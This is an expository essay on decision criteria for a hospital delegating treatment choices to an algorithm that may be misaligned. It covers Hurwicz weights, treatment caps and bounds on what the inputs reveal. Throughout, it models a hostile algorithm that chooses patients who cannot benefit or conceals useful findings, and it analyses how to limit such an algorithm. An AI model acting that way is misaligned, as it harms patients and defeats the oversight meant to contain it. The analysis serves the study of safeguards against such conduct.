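In *Games Against Nature* (1951, published 1954), John Milnor compared the criteria by listing conditions that a reasonable rule might meet and checking which rules met them. No rule meets them all. The four conditions below distinguish the main criteria. "Equal probabilities" means expected payoff when the designer, lacking evidence, gives every scenario the same probability.

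| Condition | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding or removing an option does not change how the others rank | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Adding the same amount to every option's payoff in one scenario changes nothing | no | no | yes | yes |
| Splitting one scenario into two identical ones changes nothing | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A mix of two equally good options is at least as good as either | yes | not in general | yes | yes |

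The capped group shows what these failures mean in practice. Suppose a regulator bans treatment rates above 0.2. A hospital using minimax regret had chosen 0.15, which is still allowed. But the best it can now hope for from an aligned algorithm is 0.2, so it has less to regret if it chooses a low rate. It therefore moves to 0.1, even though the ban removed only options it wasn't going to use.

Now suppose the data are perfect and the vendor agrees to compensate the hospital with the equivalent of 0.5 points per patient if the algorithm proves hostile. The payment is the same whatever the treatment rate, but it still changes the rate the hospital chooses. A maximin hospital moves from 0 to 0.25, the rate at which the two possible payoffs, 0.5 − r and r, are equal. A Hurwicz hospital with η below 1/2 goes from treating at a rate of 0.3 to treating nobody, because the best possible outcome is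 now to collect the compensation without having harmed anyone.

If every scenario is given equal probability, the decision depends on how the scenarios are divided. With only two scenarios, "aligned" and "hostile", the hospital is indifferent among all rates up to 0.3. Splitting "hostile" into "sponsored by a drug company" and "hostile for some other reason" makes misalignment twice as likely as alignment, and the hospital then treats nobody. Probabilities based on evidence don't have this problem, because splitting a scenario also splits its probability.

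The last condition concerns hedging. Suppose a hospital has two algorithms and knows that one is aligned and the other hostile, but not which. If it gives all 30 places to one of them, its payoff is either 0.3 or −0.3. If it gives each algorithm half the places, its payoff is certain to be 0. A hospital that uses the Hurwicz criterion with η = 0.4 values the gamble at 0.06, so it prefers to give one algorithm all the places. I think this is a more serious failing in medicine than changing one's mind when an unused option disappears.

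### Does the middle matter?

The Hurwicz criterion considers only the worst and best outcomes of each option. This is the most common complaint about it, but there is an argument that a designer who knows nothing about how likely the scenarios are should ignore the outcomes in between. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces this argument to a discussion paper that Hurwicz wrote at the end of 1951 and that Kenneth Arrow later helped to improve. Arrow and Hurwicz (2011), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, first published in 1972, present it as a way to characterise complete ignorance.

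A small example shows the core of the argument. At a rate of 0.3, the hospital's payoff is −0.3 with a hostile algorithm and perfect data, −0.12 with worthless data, and 0.3 with an aligned algorithm and perfect data. Replacing the middle payoff with −0.3 can't make the option better, and replacing it with 0.3 can't make it worse. Either change leaves only the payoffs −0.3 and 0.3, one of them occurring twice. A designer who knows nothing about the scenarios has no reason to care how many lead to each payoff, because that number depends only on how someone described the possibilities. The two altered options are therefore equally good. Since the original is no worse than the first and no better than the second, it must be equally good too, whatever its middle payoff.

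This argument shows that only the extremes matter, but not that the designer should combine them in a weighted sum. Maximin also depends only on the extremes, as do rules whose weights change with the gap between the extremes. The argument does not apply to minimax regret, which can rank the same two options differently depending on what other options are available.

The conclusion depends on the premise of complete ignorance, which is true of few hospitals. Most know, for example, that perfect data are rare. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* describes a rule that can use such knowledge. The designer lists a finite number of scenarios, ranks an option's payoffs from worst to best and gives each place in the ranking its own weight. With weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 on the three payoffs above, the value of a rate r is −0.3r − 0.12r + 0.4r, or −0.02r. This is highest at r = 0, so the hospital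 treats nobody, even though the best case has more weight than the worst. But the hospital now has to justify several weights instead of one, and splitting a scenario can now change its decision.

### Maximin and the status quo

Savage objected in 1951 that maximin is too pessimistic to let a decision maker learn from evidence. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove more generally that, under maximin, the policy maker can do no better than keep the status quo, whatever the data show.

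The proof uses only the situations in which the new policy is no better than the status quo. No rule can beat the status quo in those situations, so no rule can guarantee more than the status quo's worst result among them. If the status quo doesn't do even worse in other situations, always keeping it achieves the highest possible guarantee, regardless of the data.

The theorem requires that last condition, which can fail if doing nothing is most dangerous in the cases where the new policy would work, as might be true of an epidemic with an untested vaccine. The condition always holds in the capped group, because an untreated patient always counts as 0. If both the policy and the status quo could turn out arbitrarily badly, every rule is typically optimal under maximin, so the criterion gives the policy maker no guidance.

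Defenders of maximin reply that other criteria can also lead people to ignore data, and there is debate about whether minimax regret is any less prone to this. Montiel Olea and colleagues side against maximin because a series of papers has found minimax-regret rules that do respond to data in realistic problems. The objection is especially strong for a hospital because, whatever safeguards it adds, its guarantee can't exceed what it gets by ignoring the algorithm. Maximin therefore never gives it a reason to use the algorithm rather than ignore it.

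Minimax regret has a different problem in that it may not give a single answer. Montiel Olea and colleagues consider a government that wants to predict a policy's effect from experiments in other countries. If the true effect in the most similar country could differ from the effect at home by more than about 1.25 standard errors of that country's estimate, infinitely many rules tie for the smallest maximum regret. All of them sometimes assign the policy to a random share of the population. The tied rules can recommend noticeably different shares from the same data, so they suggest using the rule that randomises over the narrowest range of results.

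In the capped group, tossing a coin to choose between a rate of 0 and a rate of 0.3 has the same maximum expected regret, 0.15, as fixing the rate at 0.15. Most hospitals would presumably prefer the fixed rate, but they would need a reason other than minimax regret.

### Guarantees that fail at the edge

A designer who doubts a single probability distribution should probably also doubt the exact boundary of an ambiguity set. Ball and Kattwinkel (2024) show in *Robust Robustness* that many published maximin designs depend on that boundary being exactly right. Suppose a seller knows only that the median buyer values a product at 100. The best guarantee comes from charging 100, which brings in at least 50 per buyer on average because at least half will pay. But if the median is really 99, charging 100 may bring in nothing.

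In one example of delegation, an agent knows which projects are available and proposes one, and a principal decides whether to approve it. Both sides' payoffs from a project lie between 0 and 1, and the principal believes that every project is worth at least 0.5 to the agent. The principal can minimize the maximum regret by approving every project worth at least 2/3 to the principal, and approving any other with a probability of 0.5 divided by the agent's payoff. Regret is then at most 1/3.

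Suppose there are two projects. The first is worth 1 to the principal and 0.5 to the agent, and the second is worth 0 to the principal and 1 to the agent. The agent expects 0.5 from proposing either, and the model assumes that the agent then proposes the one the principal prefers. But if the first project is worth only 0.49 to the agent, the agent will propose the second. The principal then gets nothing, and regret rises from 0 to 1, three times the supposed maximum.

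Ball and Kattwinkel repair this by enlarging the ambiguity set to include every distribution within a small distance of it, and solving the problem again. They recommend a distance measure that reflects how far probability has to move, so that a project worth 0.49 counts as close to one worth 0.5. The new guarantee holds approximately even just outside the enlarged set. The solution can differ considerably from the original. In one pricing problem, a seller who would often have charged exactly the lowest value thought possible instead sometimes charges a range of prices slightly below it.

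Some ambiguity sets don't need this repair. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that guarantees are safe if the set fixes the average of some continuous quantity and that average isn't at the edge of what is possible. A base rate is an average of this kind, and the payoff formulas for the capped group show no sudden drop. If a hospital treats 70 per cent of a group and the base rate is 0.69 instead of 0.7, the worst case falls only from 0.1 to 0.08. In the 2025 version of *Friend or Foe*, however, revealing a very slightly larger segment at the hedge point can double the worst-case loss.

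Their paper also gives a reason not to read "maximin optimal" as a mark of quality. For any probability distribution, the design that is best under it is also maximin optimal for some ambiguity set. A vendor could therefore defend almost any design as robust by choosing the set to fit, so a regulator should ask what justifies the set's boundary before considering the guarantee.

### A guarantee first, then a best guess

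Some designers have a model they consider likely but don't fully trust. In *Robust Procurement Design*, Mishra, Patil and Pavan (2026) propose a two-step rule for a government that buys from a supplier with unknown costs. The government first shortlists all the contracts with the best possible guarantee, then chooses the one that does best under the model it considers likely. The paper compares this to an organisation in which a supervisor has to approve each project. In the oil and gas industry, for example, senior managers commonly require a project to remain viable at prices well below current levels.

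The second step is useful in procurement because many contracts tie for the best guarantee. The short list can include both a single take-it-or-leave-it contract and a menu of contracts that leaves the government at least as well off under every possible distribution of costs and better off under some.

In the capped group, however, the short list contains only one rate, because treating nobody guarantees 0 and every positive rate guarantees less. The hospital's best guess about the algorithm therefore has no effect on the choice. Mishra and colleagues also consider a looser list of all the designs that achieve some fraction of the best guarantee, but this doesn't help here because any fraction of 0 is still 0.

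It does help where 70 per cent of patients would benefit. Treating everyone guarantees 0.4. If the hospital insists on at least three quarters of that, or 0.3, it can choose any rate from 0.9 up. A hospital that expects the algorithm to be aligned and the data to be good would choose 0.9, which lets the algorithm exclude 10 patients in 100 and raises the best case from 0.4 to 0.5. But the risk that a given fraction permits depends on where the scoring puts zero. If the hospital added one point to every patient's score, the same three quarters would permit much more risk.

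A limit on the loss avoids that problem. The hospital might accept a loss of at most 10 points per 100 patients relative to ignoring the algorithm, and then do the best it can under its conjectured model. If the algorithm is probably aligned and the data are probably good, this gives a rate of 0.1 in the first group and 0.9 in the second. The Hurwicz criterion never singles out these intermediate rates. A loss limit is also more practical than η, because it is easier for a hospital board to discuss how many needless procedures it would tolerate than to discuss an abstract weight.

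### Where the weight on the worst case comes from

There is no agreed way to choose η. The 2026 version of *Friend or Foe* treats it as a preference, while the 2025 version also suggests that it could be the probability that the algorithm is misaligned. If η is a probability, it should fall when the algorithm does well in informative tests, whereas a preference for caution need not change.

Fudenberg and Liang can partly avoid the question because they use the criterion to map the options. Every point on the risk-reward frontier is optimal for some η, so a hospital could pick a point on it without specifying η. In the capped group this leaves the choice open, because the frontier is a straight line and any η other than 1/2 selects one of its ends.

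In the capped group, η can be read as exactly the probability of misalignment if the hospital is certain that the data are perfect. The worst and best cases then come from the same distribution, and only the algorithm's aim is unknown. Without that certainty, this reading no longer holds, because both cases assume perfect data. The criterion gives no weight to an aligned algorithm with worthless data, which is probably common in practice.

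As a rough example, suppose a hospital puts the probability of misalignment at 10 per cent and sets an exact quota of 30 patients in 100. If the data are perfect, the expected gain is 0.8 points per treated patient. If the data are worthless, aligned and misaligned algorithms alike have to choose at random, and the expected loss is 0.4 points per treated patient. The algorithm is therefore worth using only if the chance of perfect data is greater than one third. A hospital that set η = 0.1 would use it however small that chance was.

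### Separating the algorithm from Nature

An appendix to the 2025 version drops the assumption that Nature and the algorithm turn good or bad together. Fudenberg and Liang put a weight β on an adverse Nature and 1 − β on a favourable one, and apply these weights separately to each kind of algorithm. They return to the model in which the algorithm reports chances of benefit, and consider a single group with a base rate p below one third. If the hospital reveals an attribute that marks a share p of the group, its payoffs are:

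| | Adverse Nature | Favourable Nature |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned algorithm | −p | 0 |
| Aligned algorithm | 0 | p |

The two zeros have different causes. When Nature is adverse and the algorithm is aligned, Nature does the most harm by making the attribute uninformative. The algorithm reports this accurately, and the hospital treats nobody. When Nature is favourable and the algorithm is misaligned, the marked patients are exactly those who would benefit. Getting them treated would help the hospital, so the algorithm instead reports that the attribute is uninformative, and again nobody is treated.

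The hospital's payoff is therefore −βp if the algorithm is misaligned and (1 − β)p if it is aligned. The frontier is a straight line from (0, 0) to (−βp, (1 − β)p). For p = 0.3 and β = 0.2, it ends at (−0.06, 0.24), so the hospital can gain four times as much as it can lose. At β = 0.8, the possible loss is four times the possible gain.

If η is now the weight on misalignment alone, the value of full reliance is

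η(−βp) + (1 − η)(1 − β)p = p(1 − η − β).

Using the algorithm is worthwhile only if η and β add up to less than 1. A hospital that puts 10 per cent on misalignment should use the algorithm if β, its weight on an adverse Nature, is below 90 per cent. A hospital that puts 60 per cent on misalignment could still use it if β is below 40 per cent, whereas under the original criterion it would treat nobody.

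Fudenberg and Liang leave the same separation for the 2026 model to future work and suggest using the approach of Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci. The calculation is short for one capped group, and an exact quota makes the result less favourable to the algorithm because neither of the mixed cases is worth 0. Worthless data are the best case for the hospital if the algorithm is hostile and the worst case if it is aligned. In both cases the algorithm fills the quota at random, and with p = 0.3 the hospital loses 0.4 points per treated patient. A hospital that puts the probability of misalignment at 10 per cent should then use the algorithm only if β is below about 0.65. Changing the quota from "exactly 30" to "at most 30" raises this limit back to about 0.9, because an aligned algorithm with worthless data can then leave the places empty.

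## Restricting what the inputs can reveal

If a hospital only caps treatment, each extra unit of possible gain brings one more unit of possible loss. To improve this tradeoff, the hospital has to limit what the algorithm can learn about patients. Fudenberg and Liang describe this second safeguard with two numbers for each patient group, the *success-probability bounds*. The lower bound is the smallest chance of benefit that any value of the algorithm's inputs can indicate, and the upper bound is the largest. With bounds of 0 and 1, one input value could prove that a patient will benefit and another could prove that a patient will not. If both bounds equal the group's base rate, the inputs reveal nothing beyond what the hospital already knows.

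For the same patients, the bounds depend on which inputs the algorithm receives. A patient's age alone might indicate a 44 per cent chance of benefiting from ablation, while a detailed recording of the heart's rhythm might move that chance to 5 or 95 per cent. A hospital can tighten the bounds by withholding or blurring data. Fudenberg and Liang mention banning certain inputs, making variables coarser and using transformations that protect privacy. They assume that the hospital can find or construct an input with any bounds it wants, without knowing which findings point towards benefit. This assumption simplifies the mathematics but is hard to satisfy in practice.

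### Inputs that cannot change the decision

When a benefit scores +1 and a needless treatment scores −1, a patient is worth treating only if the chance of benefit is above one half. Suppose that 30 per cent of a group would benefit and that no finding can raise a patient's chance above 45 per cent. Every patient is then better off untreated. If the hospital sets a positive treatment rate anyway, even an aligned algorithm can only choose the patients whom treatment is expected to harm least. Fudenberg and Liang prove that the hospital should ignore the algorithm whenever the lowest and highest chances of benefit that findings can produce are on the same side of one half. If both are above it, the hospital should treat everyone.

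An input can therefore improve a prediction without changing any treatment decision. Data that separate patients with a 20 per cent chance from those with a 45 per cent chance would make the prediction more accurate, but the hospital would treat neither group. A vendor's accuracy figures don't show whether the algorithm is worth having, which depends on whether its inputs can move some patients across the treatment threshold. That threshold depends on the scoring, and would be two thirds if a needless treatment counted as −2.

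### How the bounds set the terms

Fudenberg and Liang's main example is a group with a base rate of 4/9. In a group of 180 patients, this means 80 would benefit from treatment. Since most would not, a hospital without the algorithm treats nobody and scores 0.

An aligned algorithm does best when as many patients as possible have a chance of benefit equal to the upper bound. The number is limited because the average over the group has to equal the base rate p. If a share r of patients is at the upper bound and everyone else is at the lower bound, then

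r × upper + (1 − r) × lower = p.

Solving for r gives the treatment rate at the reliance point:

r* = (p − lower) / (upper − lower).

A treated patient whose chance of benefit is c adds c − (1 − c), or 2c − 1, to the expected payoff. An aligned algorithm fills the places with patients at the upper bound, for a payoff of r*(2·upper − 1). A misaligned one uses patients at the lower bound, for a payoff of r*(2·lower − 1). The second formula requires enough patients at the lower bound to fill every place, which is the case when r* is at most one half. The ratio of the two payoffs is the slope of the frontier:

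slope = (2·upper − 1) / (2·lower − 1).

This is −1 with bounds of 0 and 1, the same as for the capped group. With bounds of 1/3 and 1, it is −3, so the hospital can gain three points for every point it can lose.

Whenever one bound is fixed below one half and the other above it, the group's frontier is still a straight line from the distrust point to the reliance point, as it is with only a cap.

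Fudenberg and Liang showed in the 2025 version that, for groups in which fewer than half would benefit, the terms are better than one-for-one only if the two bounds add up to more than 1. Bounds spaced evenly around one half add up to exactly 1, so narrowing them does not improve the terms. For example, a group with a base rate of 0.3 and bounds of 0.2 and 0.8 has a reliance rate of 1/6 and payoffs of −0.1 and 0.1. A hospital could get the same two payoffs with unrestricted data by capping treatment at 10 patients in 100, and it would treat fewer people.

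### The best bounds when treatment usually fails

When fewer than half of a group would benefit, the upper bound should always be 1. Lowering it makes the outcome worse whether the algorithm is aligned or misaligned. In the group of 180, suppose the lower bound is 1/3. With an upper bound of 0.8, the hospital treats about 43 patients and can gain about 26 points or lose about 14. With an upper bound of 1, it treats 30 patients and can gain 30 points or lose 10. When the evidence for treatment can be more conclusive, an aligned algorithm needs fewer treatment places, so a misaligned one has fewer to misuse.

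The lower bound involves a real trade-off. Raising it means that even the worst patients a hostile algorithm can find have some chance of benefiting. But if nobody's chance can be very low, then fewer patients can have a chance of 1, because the average is fixed. With the upper bound at 1 and a weight of η on the worst case, the Hurwicz value of relying on the algorithm is

r*[η(2·lower − 1) + (1 − η)] = (p − lower)/(1 − lower) − 2η(p − lower).

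Setting the derivative with respect to the lower bound to zero gives

lower = 1 − √((1 − p)/(2η)).

This solution applies when η is between (1 − p)/2 and 1/(2(1 − p)). Below that range, the formula gives a negative number, so the best lower bound is 0 and the hospital should leave the data unrestricted. Above that range, the formula gives a number higher than the base rate, and the hospital should ignore the algorithm. Fudenberg and Liang also find that designs with a reliance rate above one half never do better.

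In their worked example, p = 4/9 and η = 5/8. The formula gives a lower bound of 1/3, so the bounds are [1/3, 1] and the treatment rate is 1/6, or 30 of the 180 patients. In the best case, all 30 benefit, for a payoff of 1/6. In the worst case, 10 benefit and 20 do not, for a payoff of −1/18. The weighted value is

(5/8)(−1/18) + (3/8)(1/6) = 1/36.

With unrestricted inputs and a treatment rate of 4/9, the hospital could gain or lose 80 points, and the weighted value would be −1/9. The hospital would therefore do better to ignore the algorithm and score 0.

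Part of the improvement comes from treating fewer patients. But a cap of 30 with unrestricted data would still allow a loss of 30 points. The lower bound reduces this to 10 without changing the best case. The harsher scoring weakens this advantage. If a needless treatment counted as −2, the possible gain would be 30 either way, but the possible loss would be 30 with the restricted inputs and 60 with the cap alone.

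The table shows the best design for the same group at other weights.

| Weight on the worst case, η | Lower bound | Treatment rate | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 or less | 0 | 0.44 | −0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.33 | −0.22 | 0.33 |
| 0.625 | 0.33 | 0.17 | −0.06 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 or more | ignore the algorithm | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a cap alone, the hospital switches abruptly from full reliance to none as η passes one half. When it can also choose the bounds, it reduces its reliance gradually and stops only at η = 0.9. Very cautious hospitals, however, gain little. At η = 0.8, the hospital treats about 10 patients in 180, and the weighted value is about 0.6 points for the whole group.

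### The mirror case

When more than half of a group would benefit, the algorithm chooses whom to leave out. The lower bound should then be 0, so that the inputs can prove that a patient will not benefit. The upper bound is √(p/(2η)) for η between p/2 and 1/(2p). For smaller η, the upper bound is 1, and for larger η, the hospital ignores the algorithm.

Suppose that 100 of the 180 patients would benefit and η is again 5/8. Treating everyone scores 20 points. The formula gives an upper bound of 2/3 on any patient's chance of benefiting, and the hospital treats 150 patients and lets the algorithm exclude 30. An aligned algorithm excludes 30 who would not benefit, which raises the score to 50. A misaligned one excludes the patients most likely to benefit. At worst, 20 of those 30 would have benefited and 10 would not, so the score falls to 10. As before, the hospital can gain 30 points or lose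 10.

The simple slope formula doesn't apply here because r* is 5/6. With only 30 patients at the lower bound and 150 places to fill, even a hostile algorithm has to treat many patients who are likely to benefit.

### What such an input would be in a clinic

The bounds [1/3, 1] describe data that can be conclusive for treatment but never against it. Fudenberg and Liang suggest that a designer might believe this about heart-rhythm recordings. Some patterns of arrhythmia could be strong evidence that a patient needs an ablation, but no pattern would show decisively that the patient does not need one.

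The best case is like a medical test that has no false positives but misses most of the patients who would benefit from treatment. It flags 30 of the 180 patients, all of whom benefit, but misses 50 of the other 150 who would also benefit, so it finds three eighths of those whom treatment would help. A positive result proves that a patient would benefit, while a negative result lowers the chance only from 44 to 33 per cent. In the opposite case, a positive result proves that treatment would be useless, and a negative result raises the chance of benefit only modestly.

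This is useful because the two kinds of evidence help different algorithms. An aligned algorithm searches for a few exceptions in a group that the hospital would otherwise leave untreated. Proof that a particular patient cannot benefit is of little use in that search, but a hostile algorithm needs it.

The hospital can still use evidence of that kind while withholding it from the algorithm. For example, if doctors know that ablation rarely works after two failed attempts, they can put patients with that history in a separate group with its own base rate. The algorithm then can't use the earlier failures to pick out bad candidates within the main group.

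An upper bound of exactly 1 is probably unrealistic for most medical data. If one ablation in five fails for unforeseeable reasons, the upper bound is at most 0.8. With a lower bound of 1/3, the hospital could then gain 1.8 points for each point it could lose, instead of 3. At an upper bound of 2/3, the ratio would be back to one-to-one.

### If the lower bound is wrong

Fudenberg and Liang's formulas also show what happens when the hospital has misjudged its inputs, though they don't work out this case themselves. Suppose it adopts the design for [1/3, 1] and treats 30 patients, but some pattern in the data actually identifies patients with no chance of benefiting. A hostile algorithm can then fill all 30 places with such patients. The worst case is −1/6 instead of −1/18, and at η = 5/8 the design is worth

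(5/8)(−1/6) + (3/8)(1/6) = −1/24.

The hospital would have done better to ignore the algorithm. The value falls steadily with the true lower bound and reaches zero at 1/5, so the hospital can aim for a bound of 1/3 and still come out ahead if the true bound is 1/4.

An error in the upper bound is less dangerous because it affects only the best case. If the upper bound is really 0.8 and the hospital still treats 30 patients, the possible loss stays at 10 points but the possible gain falls from 30 to 18. The weighted value is then barely above zero.

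The cap limits the loss to 30 points whatever the true bounds are. A hospital can verify a cap by counting but has no similar way to verify a lower bound. Fudenberg and Liang acknowledge that their bounds are abstract choice variables and suggest that future work could derive the available bounds from statistical properties of the inputs.

Convenient bounds are also tempting to believe. The economist Charles Manski has long criticised policy research that draws precise conclusions from assumptions nobody can defend, which he calls "incredible certitude". *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) lists several ways this happens, including choosing assumptions because they lead to a predetermined conclusion. For example, a vendor has an obvious reason to argue for a lower bound of 1/3 if it knows its product is worth buying only when the bound is above 1/5.

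### Why noise gives the wrong kind of limit

Adding random noise to the data seems to give reliable bounds without knowing what the data mean. The standard guarantee is local differential privacy. Zarrabian, Ding and Sadeghi (2023) define it in *On the Lift, Related Privacy Measures, and Applications to Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs* as a requirement that no released value be more than a fixed number of times as likely for one kind of person as for any other. They call it "context-free" because it does not depend on how common each kind of person is.

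Here the two kinds of people are patients who would benefit and patients who would not. By Bayes' rule, a finding multiplies the odds of benefit by the ratio of its probability in the first group to its probability in the second. If noise keeps this ratio between 1/k and k, the odds stay between 1/k and k times their starting value. This limits evidence for and against treatment equally, but the hospital needs a strict limit on evidence against treatment and no limit on evidence for it.

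The following calculation for the 180 patients is not in either paper. The starting odds are 80 to 100, or 0.8. A lower bound of 1/3 corresponds to odds of 0.5, so the noise has to limit the factor to 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. The highest possible odds are then 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28, which is a chance of about 0.56. With bounds of 0.33 and 0.56, the slope is about −0.37. The hospital can gain 0.37 points for each point it can lose, compared with 1 if it adds no noise.

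Suppose a blood marker perfectly identifies the 80 patients who would benefit. To limit the factor to 1.6, the hospital reports each result correctly with probability 8/13, or about 62 per cent, and reverses it otherwise. About 88 patients then appear positive, of whom about 49 would benefit. An aligned algorithm that treats them gains about 11 points. A misaligned one that treats 88 of the apparently negative patients loses about 29 points.

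Changing the amount of noise wouldn't solve the problem. Whenever the base rate is below one half, a symmetric limit on the odds produces bounds that add up to less than 1, so the terms are worse than with unrestricted data. In this group, a factor of 1.25 or less also keeps every patient's chance at or below one half, which makes the data useless.

Zarrabian and colleagues propose a version with separate limits on how far a released value can raise or lower the probability of a sensitive feature. This seems closer to what the hospital needs, but the limits apply to every feature alike, so they restrict evidence that a patient will not benefit in the same way as evidence that the patient will. Any finite limit on lowering a probability also prevents the data from ruling out failure, and so prevents an upper bound of 1. Setting the limits also requires knowing how the data relate to the sensitive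 feature, which the hospital does not know.

More generally, if the hospital doesn't know whether a positive result favors treatment or counts against it, any noise that lets through strong evidence for treatment may also let through equally strong evidence against it. The hospital therefore needs some knowledge of what the data mean to set a one-sided bound.

### Whether data can supply the bounds

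Without further assumptions, a hospital cannot use data from past patients to estimate precisely the chance of benefit for every possible input and find the lowest, if the inputs never repeat exactly. Scans and rhythm recordings practically never do. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves that for such inputs, confidence intervals that are valid however the inputs relate to the outcome can't become precise, no matter how large the sample is.

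If every patient's true chance were 4/9, for instance, Barber's formula implies that 90 per cent confidence intervals would be at least 0.89 long on average. The intervals must be this wide because no finite set of records can rule out a finer pattern that determines each patient's outcome. Statisticians can get narrower intervals by assuming that similar inputs imply similar chances. But this assumption excludes the irregular patterns that worry a hospital that fears a hostile algorithm.

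Barber's result does not apply to inputs with only a few possible values, such as age band or sex, and an algorithm can combine these inputs to learn more than each reveals alone. Suppose that two markers occur independently, each in half of the patients. Patients with exactly one marker have an 8/9 chance of benefiting, and everyone else has none. Knowing about only one marker leaves a patient's chance at 4/9, so each marker looks harmless. A hospital that approved its inputs one at a time would miss that the two markers together identify the half of patients who cannot benefit.

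Medical journals usually report trial results this way, one characteristic at a time. *Partial Identification of Personalized Treatment Response with Trial-reported Analyses of Binary Subgroups* (Li, Litvin and Manski, 2022) examines a trial in which 4,687 patients with type 2 diabetes took the drug empagliflozin. When patients were split by age, sex or blood-sugar control alone, the rate of cardiovascular death, non-fatal heart attack or non-fatal stroke was between 9.1 and 11.4 per cent in every group. But for each of the eight combinations of the three characteristics, such as older women with poor blood-sugar control, the published figures were consistent with any rate from practically 0 to practically 100 per cent.

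The ranges became useful only when Li and colleagues added an assumption. If changing a single characteristic shifts the rate by no more than 5 percentage points, every combination has a rate between 2 and about 19 per cent. With limits of 10 or 20 points, the upper bounds were still informative, but most of the lower ones were not. They used the 5-point limit as an illustration and did not claim that doctors should believe it. They also described a simpler assumption, in which experts state the lowest and highest rate they consider possible for each kind of patient. Fudenberg and Liang's designer needs the same kind of bounds.

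Hospital records can also mislead about a treatment's effect, because doctors chose who received it. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, discuss the Women's Health Initiative, a large American project that studied hormone therapy both by observation and in a trial. The observational data suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40 to 50 per cent, but researchers had to stop the trial's hormone arm early because heart disease was more common among the women taking the therapy. A hospital that had derived its bounds from the observational data could have been wrong about the direction of the effect.

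Sensitivity analysis deals with this by assuming a limit on how much unrecorded factors influenced doctors' choices. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) expresses the limit as a number, Λ. If half of the patients with the same recorded characteristics were treated, Λ = 2 means that unrecorded factors could have made an individual's probability of treatment as low as one third or as high as two thirds. The method then finds the policy with the best worst-case result under that limit. In data from a US job-training programme, the conventional method recommended training almost everyone. As Λ rose, the paper's method became more selective and favoured people with more education but lower past earnings.

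A hospital could use this approach to calculate a range for the benefit of ablation. But policymakers choose Λ based on what they believe the records leave out, so the hospital would have to defend Λ instead of the bounds. For scans and other rich inputs, it would still face the problem Barber identified.

### Knowing the direction of a marker

Limited clinical knowledge is enough in one simple case. Suppose that 30 of the 180 patients carry a marker, and doctors are confident that carriers are at least as likely to benefit as everyone else. Even if all 30 carriers benefit, 50 of the 80 beneficiaries must be among the 150 non-carriers. A non-carrier's chance of benefiting is therefore at least 1/3, and a carrier's is at least the base rate of 4/9. Every patient's chance is then within [1/3, 1], the bounds the hospital wanted.

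The reasoning uses a bound that Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis published in 1953. *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (2021) applies it to predicting illness when public data give the overall rates of obesity and liver cirrhosis, but not the rate of cirrhosis among obese people. If carriers make up a share r₁ of the group and non-carriers a share r₀, the chance p₀ for a non-carrier satisfies

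max[0, (p − r₁)/r₀] ≤ p₀ ≤ min(1, p/r₀).

For the 180 patients, the lower bound is (4/9 − 1/6)/(5/6) = 1/3. The same method works for any base rate below one half, and it gives the optimal lower bound if the share of carriers equals the reliance rate r*. But the bound is valid only if the marker is a good sign. If it is actually a bad sign, all 30 carriers may be patients who cannot benefit, so the true lower bound is 0 and the design is worth −1/24.

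A hospital that knows this much hardly needs the algorithm, because it can treat the 30 carriers itself. In the best case it gains 30 points, as it would with an aligned algorithm. In the worst case, carriers are no more likely to benefit than anyone else, and the hospital loses about 3 points on average instead of 10. The same is true of a coarse score with a few levels. If a trial shows the success rate at each level, the hospital can decide for itself which levels of patients to treat.

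Restricting inputs is therefore most useful when the data are too complex for the hospital to interpret but experts can defend a lower bound on a patient's chance of benefiting. For heart-rhythm recordings, cardiologists would have to explain why no pattern or combination of patterns could lower that chance below a certain level. In the example they could aim for one third, but the design is worthwhile as long as the true figure is above one fifth. If they can't defend even one fifth, the hospital should assume a lower bound of 0, and at η = 5/8 it should not use the algorithm for this group.

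## Choosing which patient groups to delegate

Once a hospital can restrict the algorithm's inputs, delegation is more worthwhile in some patient groups than in others. Fudenberg and Liang's Theorem 2 gives a rule for choosing the groups. The hospital should rely on the algorithm first in groups whose base rate p is closest to one half. As it grows more cautious, it should withdraw first from groups where treatment almost never or almost always works.

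Each group has a cutoff, and the hospital delegates the group if its weight on the worst case, η, is below

1 / (1 + 2|p − 1/2|).

The cutoff is 1 for an evenly split group and falls towards 1/2 as the base rate approaches 0 or 1. A hospital that weights the best case at least as heavily as the worst therefore delegates every group, so the order matters only to more cautious hospitals.

### Where the cutoff comes from

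When the share of a group that would benefit, p, is less than half, the best input restrictions allow a possible loss of 1 − 2·lower for each possible gain of 1, where lower is the lower bound on a patient's chance of benefiting. Raising this bound shrinks the loss, but the bound can't exceed p, because the lowest chance in a group can't be higher than the average. The possible gain is therefore less than 1/(1 − 2p) times the possible loss.

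In a group where the share who would benefit, p, is more than half, the algorithm chooses whom to spare, and the same argument limits the gain per point of loss to 1/(2p − 1). Both limits equal 1/(2|p − 1/2|). Under the Hurwicz criterion, a gamble is acceptable only if the gain per point of loss is above η/(1 − η), so setting η/(1 − η) equal to the limit gives the cutoff.

With only a cap, every group has the same terms and the same cutoff of one half. The order among groups comes entirely from the input restrictions, so a hospital that can't enforce those restrictions has no reason to follow the order.

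### Three age groups

Fudenberg and Liang illustrate the rule with three age groups. The last column applies their formulas at η = 0.6.

| Age group | Base rate | Limit on gain per point of loss | Cutoff | Treatment rate at η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | 9 | 0.90 | 18% |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | 2.5 | 0.71 | 92% |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 0 |

At η = 0.6, the hospital needs at least 1.5 points of possible gain for each point of possible loss. No input restriction can achieve that ratio for the over-75s, so the hospital ignores the algorithm for that group and treats none of them. It delegates decisions for the other two groups to the algorithm.

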